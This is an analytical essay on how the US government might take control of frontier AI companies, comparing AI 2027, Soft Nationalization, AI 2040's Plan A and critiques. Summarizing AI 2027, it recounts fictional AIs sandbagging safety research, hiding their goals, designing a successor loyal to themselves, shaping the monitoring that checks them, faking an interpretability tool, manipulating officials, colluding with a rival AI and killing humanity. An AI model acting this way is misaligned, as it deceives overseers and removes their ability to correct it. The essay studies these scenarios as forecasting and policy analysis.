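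The White House changes its mind in August, though no single event prompts the change. When AI only doubled or tripled research speed, officials could dismiss it as the equivalent of good personal assistants. Now it makes OpenBrain's research 25 times faster, and months of surprises have made officials less skeptical. Defense officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or whether a six-month lead would let one country blind another's defenses. The President wonders whether the AIs are really on America's side. OpenBrain tells him it has tested them extensively and they are fully obedient.

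Most of the measures that follow concern China. The government tightens export controls on chips and orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. It also wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which catches the last spy. It gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to Agent-3. Officials also make plans in case the US loses its lead. One plan is to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the data centers of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. Another is for the Pentagon to attack Chinese data centers.

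A much smaller group plans for an AI that escapes human control. It worries most that the AI might ally itself with a foreign government, and nobody is sure how to prevent that. The group and the company agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. Diplomats study what an arms control treaty might look like, but the administration prefers to extend its lead, and China's overtures fail.

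### The memo and the committee

Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, each at about 50 times human thinking speed, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The safety team finds signs that the model is deceiving them. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks. Noise should make them worse, so Agent-4 had most likely been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Tools that partly read the model's internal states also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

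None of this is conclusive. The team writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team knows more. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and members of the safety team. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and call for a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join the call.

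White House officials are already uneasy about OpenBrain after a year of surprises, and public anger over the leak now gives them a political reason to act. *AI 2027* attributes their response to three concerns: fear that the AI is misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), fear of so much power in one private company, and ordinary worries such as job losses.

The government expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea after intense staff protests. They tell the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established much-needed oversight.

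This committee is the first body in the story through which officials share in running the company. It comes late, first meeting about two months before superintelligence, which arrives in December 2027 in the faster of the scenario's two endings. By then, AI has already surpassed all humans at coding, in March, and at all AI research, in August. Agent-4 makes about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in each month the government waits.

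The Oversight Committee is weaker than its title suggests. It exists because OpenBrain agreed to amend a contract, and Congress has passed no law defining its powers. When it meets to discuss Agent-4, it hears from OpenBrain's own researchers and executives. The worried researchers want to stop all internal use of the model. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or got a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

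### Ten votes

The committee votes six to four, to keep using Agent-4 in one version of the scenario and to slow down and reassess in the other. Two members changing their votes would turn one result into the other, but *AI 2027* doesn't identify them. It attributes the cautious vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, though both are just as present in the version where the committee carries on.

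*AI 2027* doesn't claim that the two outcomes are equally likely, although the close vote makes them look that way. Its writers started with the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then returned to the same starting point and wrote the slowdown ending as their best guess at how people might remain in control. According to the website's summary, the company and Defense Department officials who make the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. This makes the cautious vote the more surprising of the two.

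### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain quickly edits the Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and does a little retraining. The warning signs disappear, but their cause remains. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, and secretly builds it to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

Agent-5 is in use inside OpenBrain by November. The company has older models check its work, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't follow what it does, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. It uses its access to the company's messages and email to work out what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and makes sure none appears. It also produces evidence to earn the members' trust. For instance, it builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

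The members are easy to convince because they have already decided once that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. According to an appendix to *AI 2027*, the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because there is a plausible case for trusting it and its audience wants to believe that case.

The committee is delighted at the chance to beat China, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy. A desperate China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the President agrees. By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and most people with access spend hours a day with it. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans had a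 plausible chance of controlling their future.

Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions in 2028, and officials almost always grant it. Agent-5 persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries build vast numbers of robots and weapons under AI management. In 2029 the AIs negotiate a peace treaty whose real purpose is to divide the future between themselves, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

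The President, the committee and the contract all remain in place throughout, and no law or coup takes away the government's authority. But the people in charge depend for their information on the system they are supposed to supervise. Whether a better committee could avoid this depends on officials' competence as well as on AI. The story largely leaves out one possible source of independent information, OpenBrain's American rivals. They have strong models of their own and a strong incentive to look for a scandal, yet they play almost no part in this ending after October.

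### The slowdown ending

In the other version, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its alignment team five times as large. The researchers take copies of Agent-4 saved in earlier weeks, isolate them from one another and ask them the same questions about their research. The copies contradict one another, which convinces OpenBrain's leaders that Agent-4 has been hiding its results, and they shut it down.

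Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but the researchers can read its reasoning in English. Agent-4 could by then speed up AI research by a factor of 70, compared with only 20 for Safer-1. OpenBrain has spent October training a less capable model than the one it had in September, and DeepCent is catching up.

This loss of speed leads to the largest government intervention in either ending. In November 2027 the President negotiates with the heads of the other American AGI companies, who want to keep their power and have a lower opinion of OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. They agree to support "a form of soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The President then uses the DPA to effectively shut down the five leading rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

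The seizure depends on the consent of the rival chief executives. They don't sue, and they accept token payments when they could have held out for enormous ones. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership. AI 2027 had warned, in describing the August plan, that the seizure would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the executives resisted. Because they don't resist, the scenario doesn't test whether a seizure under the DPA would hold up in court. The compute goes to OpenBrain, a private company worth $10 trillion by February 2028, rather than to the government.

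### The compute arithmetic

Before the merger, OpenBrain can use 20% of the world's AI compute. All American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. The merger raises OpenBrain's share to 50%.

| Share of world AI compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other American users | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 20% |
| OpenBrain compared with China | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

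OpenBrain's advantage over China therefore grows two and a half times without anyone making a new chip. If it had all of the American 70%, its advantage would be 7 to 1. But *AI 2027* assumes in a footnote that OpenBrain can't easily absorb the last 20 points, because those chips sit in many small clusters, do critical work for someone else, or are too hard to gather and protect well enough.

The comparison with China is simplified because it counts all Chinese compute as DeepCent's. According to another footnote, DeepCent can use only about three-quarters of it in August. That would give DeepCent 7.5% of the world's compute and make the ratios about 2.7 to 1 before the merger and 6.7 to 1 after it.

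The shares are based on a supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projected that the leading company would grow from about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20% three years later. For illustration, Dean supposed that OpenAI would lead with 20%. Google's AGI work would then have 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta 6%, for a total of 45%. OpenBrain would need two-thirds of that total to gain its 30 percentage points, which is consistent with the scenario's phrase "most of their compute". Dean gives China's AGI effort 12% rather than 10%, and at that level the merger would raise the American advantage from about 1.7:1 to about 4.2:1.

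Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Dean had expected the leading developer to have about 9% around then, so compute seems to be concentrating at the top slightly faster than he forecast. But the five developers with the most compute, all American, probably had less than half of the world total. Merging all five then would have produced a project somewhat smaller than the one in the scenario. To reach 50%, they would have to keep growing faster than the industry as a whole, as Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to do.

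AI 2027 gives less attention to the fact that AI companies don't own most of their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their executives couldn't sell those chips even if they were willing to cooperate. The President would also have to make a deal with the owners, who might want more than token payments. As an example of market prices, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2.

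Despite OpenBrain's new compute, the two countries have AIs of about the same ability in December 2027. By February 2028 OpenBrain's AI, with five times the compute, speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's. Some of the difference in overall progress comes from American cyberattacks, which by then slow the Chinese project by 40%. AI 2027 predicts that compute will matter more than it used to because AIs now do all the research on both sides, so a few brilliant people can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China draws the same conclusion and considers going to war to stop the United States from getting too far ahead.

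### The enlarged committee

The merger creates a new leadership in which chief executives and government officials balance one another, under the President's overall supervision. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. These 10 to 20 people control the world's most powerful AI, and some of them fantasize about using it to take over.

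A few executives and security staff could secretly train the AI to obey them while it appeared to obey everyone, then have it build the same loyalty into its successors. The President could more openly claim command of the AIs as commander-in-chief. In the story, everyone holds back, partly out of decency and partly for fear that an ally or the AI itself would betray the plot. It also helps that people can read the new model's reasoning, where a hidden loyalty would show up.

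The committee adopts several rules to protect its members from one another:

- Changes to the Spec need the sign-off of the full committee. *AI 2027* doesn't specify whether that means a unanimous vote.
- The AI must put the committee's formal orders above those of any single project leader, and a leader's orders above those of other staff.
- The AI shouldn't help with any unapproved attempt to change the goals of future AIs.
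- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every conversation with the models, apart from those of ordinary consumers, who don't have access to the strongest models.

The shared logs are first seriously tested in the 2028 election, when the Vice President is running and the AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The members don't all support the same candidate, and the logs prevent any of them from asking the AI for help in secret. They give both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because a member on the losing side could go to the press.

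These rules protect committee members from one another much more than they protect the public from the committee. Congress would find out about a plot mainly if a committee member decided to reveal it. When the opposition candidate says that Congress should control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow and vaguely describes the committee as a group of national security experts and technocrats. Most voters accept this answer.

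In an appendix, *AI 2027* argues that the arrangement can't last. People would eventually realize how much power the committee has and demand that it give the power back. The committee would then have to either agree, perhaps by handing control to Congress first, or use the AI to end democracy. *AI 2027* considers both outcomes plausible and says the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028. The website's summary labels the end of this branch "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" in its timeline and lists, among the scenario's main lessons, that a small group with total control over superintelligence could seize total power.

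In the story, the committee uses its position in a way that is largely good for the world. Its AI makes a deal with China's misaligned AI in July 2028, the Vice President wins the election, and poverty disappears over the following years. Around 2030, the AIs help Chinese protesters overthrow the Communist Party in a bloodless coup. Countries then join a world government called the United Nations that is obviously under American control.

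### Neither ending is a plan

AI 2027 warns twice that it is not recommending the events it describes. It supports the committee's vote for the slowdown but doesn't endorse many of the later decisions in either branch. It also considers the slowdown ending optimistic about how easily researchers could align a superintelligence. After the vote, OpenBrain goes from a model it knows to be misaligned to an apparently aligned superintelligence in about six months, and by the end its experts can't follow the work. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close.

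The last appendix of *AI 2027* describes the slowdown as the authors' best guess at how the world could "successfully muddle through". That outcome takes luck, rude awakenings, intense technical work and virtuous people winning the power struggles. *AI 2027* says many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and asks those people to write ten pages on what they expect to happen instead.

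## Scenarios in which the companies stay private

Aschenbrenner's forecast and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* both put the leading American AI companies into a single project. Other writers expect or recommend that the US government direct the work while the companies remain separate and privately owned. They assume that even a government frightened of AI can get what it wants without the trouble of running the companies.

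### The argument for gradual control

Cheng and Katzke made the case in August 2024 in *Soft Nationalization*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. The US government has treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades, so they expect it to tighten its control of AI as AI becomes more important to that superiority. For the same reason, they expect it not to slow American AI research unless an international agreement also binds China.

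The essay gives three reasons why tightening government control should stop short of ownership. First, officials would worry about losing the American lead, because nationalization removes competitors, incentives and variety in approaches. Second, the companies are very large. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when the essay appeared, and Nvidia, which had about 80% of the market for AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. Seizing only the AI divisions would be easier, but those divisions are tied into the rest of each company, and shareholders would fight the seizure. Third, the government has many cheaper options.

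Nvidia's size matters least here, since a government could direct AGI research without owning the company that makes the chips. The point about entangled divisions applies much better to Google and Meta than to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is the models. The value of competition depends on how long officials think the race will last. Several rival teams are a good way to get better products over ten years, but an official who thinks the next six months will decide the race may prefer to pool the chips, as the President does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

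The argument relies mostly on the remaining, less drastic options. Each of Cheng and Katzke's thirteen sets of levers ranges from mild to drastic.

| Set of levers | A mild version | A drastic version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Live data on usage and incidents | Permanent officials inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government-appointed executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merging AI teams into a federal agency |
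| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a threshold |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A federal agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports of misuse | A federal agency that decides all uses |
| Compute | Reports on chips and clusters | Public ownership of the major clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Conscription of key researchers |
| Research | Classification of some findings | Government ownership of the results |
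| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Federal teams that attack the defenses to test them |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
| Shares | A minority stake | A full buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

*Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will assemble a package of policy levers for each problem as it comes up, strong enough to deal with the danger but still legally and politically feasible. The government doesn't have to decide on a takeover, and a lever that one administration uses for one purpose remains available for others. Merging a company into a federal agency is possible, but it is the most extreme option in one category of levers, and the government can usually get what it needs from other categories first.

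Three invented cases show how this might work. Cheng and Katzke call them illustrations and don't claim that any of them is likely.

| Date | What goes wrong | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top researchers, with yearly salaries in the tens of millions of dollars | Restricts where key researchers can work and travel, places liaisons in the companies to identify them, and funds joint projects that pay well upfront |
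| Late 2029 | The press learns that China has made breakthroughs in swarms of autonomous combat drones | Requires military AI work, security clearances and chip permits, restricts the export of research, and puts its own people on company boards |
| 2035 | A biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target an ethnic group or a single person | Buys the start-up, takes over its staff, bans the technique and licenses similar research |

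The frontier AI companies stay private in all three cases. The government takes full ownership only in the last one, and only of a single start-up with one dangerous technique. But the cases are spread over eight years, and AI research doesn't speed itself up in any of them. In the better-known forecasts, a merger is attractive because of an intelligence explosion, so these cases don't test the argument under the conditions where it is weakest.

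In a comment on the essay, one of its authors writes that policymakers think about present security problems while AI researchers think about superintelligence, and that officials may take three to five years to become equally concerned. In the meantime they would pull many of the levers, and whether those worked would probably determine whether the government went on to full nationalization. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because officials would only have to try other measures first, not reject a takeover forever. But it depends on the three to five years. In *AI 2027* the government also escalates step by step, but it goes from a first contract to seats in management in about a year.

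Gradual control could also be hard to notice. Another commenter wonders whether informal, unannounced pressure could give the government as much power as nationalization would. If so, an observer who waited for a new law or a seizure of the companies would miss the change.

### Plan A, a recommendation with predictions inside it

In July 2026, fifteen months after publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes a course of action called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Companies in many countries develop AI slowly and in public until 2040, and nobody merges them.

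Plan A is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt it, though its launch post calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Plan A predicts what would happen if governments did adopt it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario has America make only good choices, while all other countries behave as they naturally would and cheat when that benefits them.

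China's consent therefore has to be plausible, and the authors think it is, because Beijing too worries about social disruption and losing control of AI. China is also behind in AI development, so enforced parity would improve its position.

They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports individual estimates of 3 to 15%, and a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. With 10% as a round figure for adoption, the chance that governments sign a deal and it is still in good order a decade later is about 5%. Even if governments carry out Plan A, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

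The text is hard to use as evidence because it mixes advice with prediction. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts, complained that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that many readers had the same problem, and that Larsen pointed them to a supplement that separates the two. The useful parts for a forecast of the American government are the pressures that build up before 2029 and the account of how a deal would work, but not the President's wise decision in between, which the authors stipulated.

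### From the 2028 election to a shared ceiling

The story starts from roughly the same conditions as *AI 2027*, but on a later schedule. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which changes little, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and both candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas for responding to it.

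After several shocks like the one that Anthropic's Mythos model gave Washington in 2026, none of them decisive alone, officials conclude that they have no control over events as long as the race with China continues. Their analysts keep telling them that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it, so the new President proposes joint regulation to Beijing. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived about a year later, in 2030.

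The deal outlined in *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, begins with a pause. Each country declares its computing infrastructure and all new training runs stop, probably under a system that checks that chips are only running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called total research transparency, which requires companies to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while conversations with customers stay private.

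Neither government trusts the other, so the arrangement has to work even if both try to cheat. It relies on chips because they are easy to find. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in places where Washington or Beijing has strong influence. Inspectors at the factories make sure new chips go to licensed buyers. Most existing chips sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centers, where auditors from the other country can see what they are doing. Alexander says the monitoring technology is one or two years from being ready. 80,000 Hours says it would cost a few billion dollars at first and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data center.

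If China hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, its secret project would have about one sixty-sixth of the compute in its declared data centers. By Plan A's calculation, such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That delay is reassuring, but it is limited. Treaties also break down over time. Alexander cites the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia and the United States stopped observing fully in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training will eventually fit into a building that no inspector would notice. Plan A therefore slows AI progress rather than stopping it.

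In this scenario, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies keep training and selling models, but the US and Chinese governments cap how capable a model may be. The two governments raise the cap together and by the same amount until the mid-2030s, when they hold it at the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of AIs at that level then spend years working out how to make a superintelligence safe.

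The plan also makes new data centers easy to destroy, because if the agreement broke down after years of construction, the renewed race would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as the old one. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's data centers, or the Americans might build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the rival could destroy the machines without killing anyone or starting a world war. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

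### Why nobody merges the companies

The merger in *AI 2027* is meant to widen the American lead over China in compute. Under a shared limit on training, a wider lead would be of little use, since neither country could train anything above the limit. It would also frighten the Chinese government, which could see it as preparation for breaking the deal. Stopping the race would therefore remove the best argument for pooling the companies' chips.

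The authors also want to avoid a monopoly, whoever holds it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would be terrible for a few chief executives to control a few armies of AI geniuses, or for a president to control one. He wants dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders, until advanced AI is an ordinary product with several equivalent suppliers and public information about what went into it. Larsen described a similar process to Axios, lasting many years, perhaps a decade.

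Under Plan A, officials regulate the companies from outside instead of helping to run one, as they do on the Oversight Committee. They license chip buyers, inspect data centers and hold every company to the same limit. Each country regulates only its own companies, and there is no global authority.

The committee also depends on OpenBrain's own staff and AI for information, while Plan A's regulators can read the published research and compare notes with foreign auditors. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each model's actions and report anything suspicious to people, so fooling everyone involved would take a much larger conspiracy than fooling the committee.

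The committee can settle a disagreement by a six-to-four vote. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's agreement has no actual decision procedures. That gap would matter most for the ceiling, because the two governments have to raise it together and neither could outvote the other if they disagreed about whether the next step is safe.

Plan A also leaves private owners with less control than they have today. Shareholders keep their shares and companies keep their customers, but a company can no longer keep its methods secret, choose where to put its chips or decide how capable its next model will be. Cheng and Katzke's table lists most of the policy levers this would require, including chip permits, limits on training, compulsory sharing of research and off switches. The main difference is that a government worried about spies would classify the research,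 whereas under Plan A it would be published.

### The takeover that the plan leaves out

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan B the United States sabotages foreign projects to gain time. In Plan C it uses up its lead on safety work, much as in *AI 2027*. Plan D is a race to develop AGI, and Plan S shuts development down. None of them is defined by a government takeover of the companies.

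A reader of the launch post noticed the omission and made a good case that it matters. The reader argued that if voters dislike AI companies and both candidates are competing to sound bold, the simplest promise wins, and "take them over" is simpler than a treaty with chip inspections. The reader pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol outright. The reader also argued that the plan's premises conflict, because a government would have reason to make a deal with China only if it believed superintelligence was close and dangerous, and a government that believed this wouldn't leave superintelligence in private hands.

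The electoral argument is strong, and *AI 2040*'s description of the campaign makes it stronger. The claim of inconsistency is less convincing, because a nationalized OpenAI would still be racing DeepSeek, and that race is what leads to the deal. The deal doesn't require a takeover, since inspectors can count chips whether a company or a ministry owns them, though a president could seize the companies first and negotiate afterwards.

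*AI 2040* presents itself as a stress test of a policy. Friedman makes the more fundamental objection that a stress test can't simply assume the political transformation the policy depends on, and *AI 2040* openly assumes it on the American side. Recent diplomacy gives his doubts some support. In September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, though Trump and Xi might cooperate on a few of the most dangerous risks. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, also says it isn't likely to happen, but argues that a partial or badly executed version would still help because verification and transparency provide most of the benefit.

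Kokotajlo has since changed the order of events and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American development would also slow China's. The early measures he suggests include chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and a rule that companies use, say, 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research.

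This brings Plan A closer to gradual control, since Washington could cap research compute on its own. It also contradicts *Soft Nationalization*, which predicts that the United States won't slow its companies without a deal that includes China. Cheng and Katzke are probably right about how officials have reasoned so far. Kokotajlo's version would need officials to accept that slowing down doesn't automatically give China the lead. That is easier to believe while Chinese companies are copying American methods than it would be if they had caught up.

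### Other maps of the future

In another AI Futures Project scenario, from January 2026, superhuman AIs compete with one another for control, and the US government reacts somewhat more competently than in *AI 2027*. Rivalry among the companies could help officials, because expert competitors would be ready to report a dangerous model. Competition among the AIs is less reassuring, because they could also make deals with each other, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

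*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), builds five scenarios around whether automated research leads quickly to general-purpose AI agents or progress levels off into narrower tools, and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. CFG consulted the work on *AI 2027*, but offers its scenarios to explore possible futures rather than to predict the most likely one.

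Its second question is about concentration, which is easy to confuse with government control. One company could outgrow its rivals and dominate while officials only watch, or a government could direct five competing companies through the levers in Cheng and Katzke's table. The first question raises the possibility that progress levels off, which Aschenbrenner, *AI 2027* and Plan A all set aside. In that case, the frightening demonstrations may never come, and the companies may stay private because nobody in Washington sees a reason to take them over.

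In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, describe four scenarios. In the "light-touch" scenario, which is much like today's world, companies carry on with little interference. In the second, a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In the third, countries hold each other back with sabotage and threats of it. Barnett and Scher favor the fourth, in which governments build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and then use them. They consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the other three, so they see keeping the companies private as no safer in itself than nationalizing them.

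## What would make Washington act, and when

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both expect the US government to act late, but for different reasons. In *Situational Awareness*, officials hold back until an expert consensus and a few shocks convince them that superintelligence is close. In *AI 2027*, the President and his advisers are convinced by May 2027 that AGI is probably imminent, but they leave OpenBrain's executives in charge for another five months, until a leaked memo makes doing so politically damaging.

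If Aschenbrenner is right, officials' beliefs are the main sign of when Washington will act. In *AI 2027*, public anger matters too. Fear of China leads US officials to tighten security, but they take seats in OpenBrain's management only when they also fear the company and its AI, and when voters are angry.

The leak also makes the date of government action in *AI 2027* harder to predict, because a leak depends on one employee's decision rather than on a consensus that can build as evidence accumulates. Still, the White House in the story is nervous before the memo appears, so another scandal might have had the same effect a few months earlier or later.

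### Bombs and electricity

One can accept most of what Aschenbrenner writes about AI and still doubt that the state would take it over. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply from July 2024, points out that armies also depend on electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Private firms supply most of these, and the government is often not even their largest customer. The government keeps only the last few steps of weapons production secret. A rival with plenty of electricity and good jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers.

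On this view, nuclear weapons are a misleading precedent because the state controls an unusually large part of their production. Unlike a finished nuclear bomb, an AI model may be closer to a raw material that becomes a weapon only when someone adds software, data and equipment. The essay cites Aschenbrenner's own evidence that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, while Devin, a coding agent that adds its own software to a model, solved 14 to 23%. If the added parts provide most of the military value, the government can guard those and leave the models to the companies.

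A commenter on the essay replies that AGI has a bottleneck that electricity lacks, which is training the model on a cluster that costs around $100 billion. A spy who copies the weights can skip that step. This is a good reason for the government to guard the weights closely, but a weaker reason to merge the companies, since security terms in a contract might be enough.

Another commenter worries that governments will become alarmed too late. The first AI that frightens them might already be able to do AI research, and by then the necessary code, theory and chips could be so widespread that shutting down the first developer would gain only about a year. Governments would have longer if the first alarming system could do many ordinary jobs but couldn't improve AI, because they could gain control of the large clusters in the meantime. A third commenter doubts that officials would stand aside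 in either case, since they could go to the company and propose working together without telling the public.

The two forecasts give the government very different amounts of time to act. In *AI 2027*, officials see Agent-2 in February 2027, and AI surpasses all human AI researchers six months later, in August. The government takes eight months to get its seats on the Oversight Committee. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, officials become worried in 2026/27 and the intelligence explosion is under way in 2028/29, which leaves about two years. A government that needed eight months would be early in Aschenbrenner's forecast but late in *AI 2027*, so the forecasts disagree about Washington partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

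### Alarm without deaths

Unlike Covid, a dangerous AI capability may exist for months without hurting anyone. The *AI 2027* team's round-up of criticism includes opposing views on whether voters would care. Philip, host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thinks the scenario underestimates public anger at AIs that can hack by themselves. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, thinks people won't take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models.

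The team defended its prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI in 2027 when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. It argued that the scariest capabilities would be secret and that the poll is hard to move. Climate change had scored 1% the month before. But in the story, the share reaches 20% in October 2027, after the leak. If the poll is hard to move, a newspaper article about internal tests probably couldn't cause that increase alone. Job losses would have to account for much of it, and in the story, hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped by then.

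### Advisers from the industry

In *AI 2027*, the President decides against nationalization on the advice of tech leaders. That fairly described the Trump administration in early 2025. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, dismissed safety concerns as the work of a "doomer industrial complex".

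Harms thought it a mistake to expect basically sane, predictable AI policy from this administration. The *AI 2027* team answered that the quality of policy varied wildly, but that officials had just followed good advice in moving to keep Nvidia's H20 chips from China. Later events weakened that example, because by May 2026 Dubach found that export controls had loosened. Sacks, an adviser from the industry, had argued for loosening them, which suggests that such advisers can help undo security measures as well as prevent them.

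### How long a company can keep its best model secret

The leak in *AI 2027* has such an effect because the public knows so little. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027, and its American rivals don't release models approaching OpenBrain's January coding ability until July. Harms, however, expects companies to release their advanced models. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that they might have to, because investors and governments are betting on predictions about AI and will want to see successful products as the sums grow.

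*AI 2027* replies that the intelligence explosion takes about a year, and that private demonstrations can keep investors interested for that long. It cites Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $30 billion although it had never made a product. This reply works only if the explosion is that short. If it took three or four years, a company would have to sell something close to its best model to pay for the next one, and the public would see most of what officials see.

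### Whether the capability dates were too early

Aschenbrenner's critics also doubted that AI would be frightening enough by 2027 to make Washington act. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models matched patterns without reasoning, so they would fail at problems unlike those in their training data. GPT-4, for example, got at most 10% of arithmetic problems right when the numbers had five or more digits. Good public training data might run out around 2028. Models also made things up, and an automated researcher that built new work on invented results would soon be useless. AI researchers in one survey did not expect even odds of automating work like their own until 2060.

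The objection about reasoning has not held up. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. The flaws were previously unknown, so the model couldn't have copied them from its training data. A shortage of data did not stop progress either. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete was doubling every four months, faster than the five and a half months *AI 2027* had assumed.

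Kannegieter's point about reliability has held up better, because models still make things up. But it matters less for what would make Washington act. A model that finds a usable security flaw in only one of a hundred attempts is still frightening, because a hacker can run it a hundred times and check the results.

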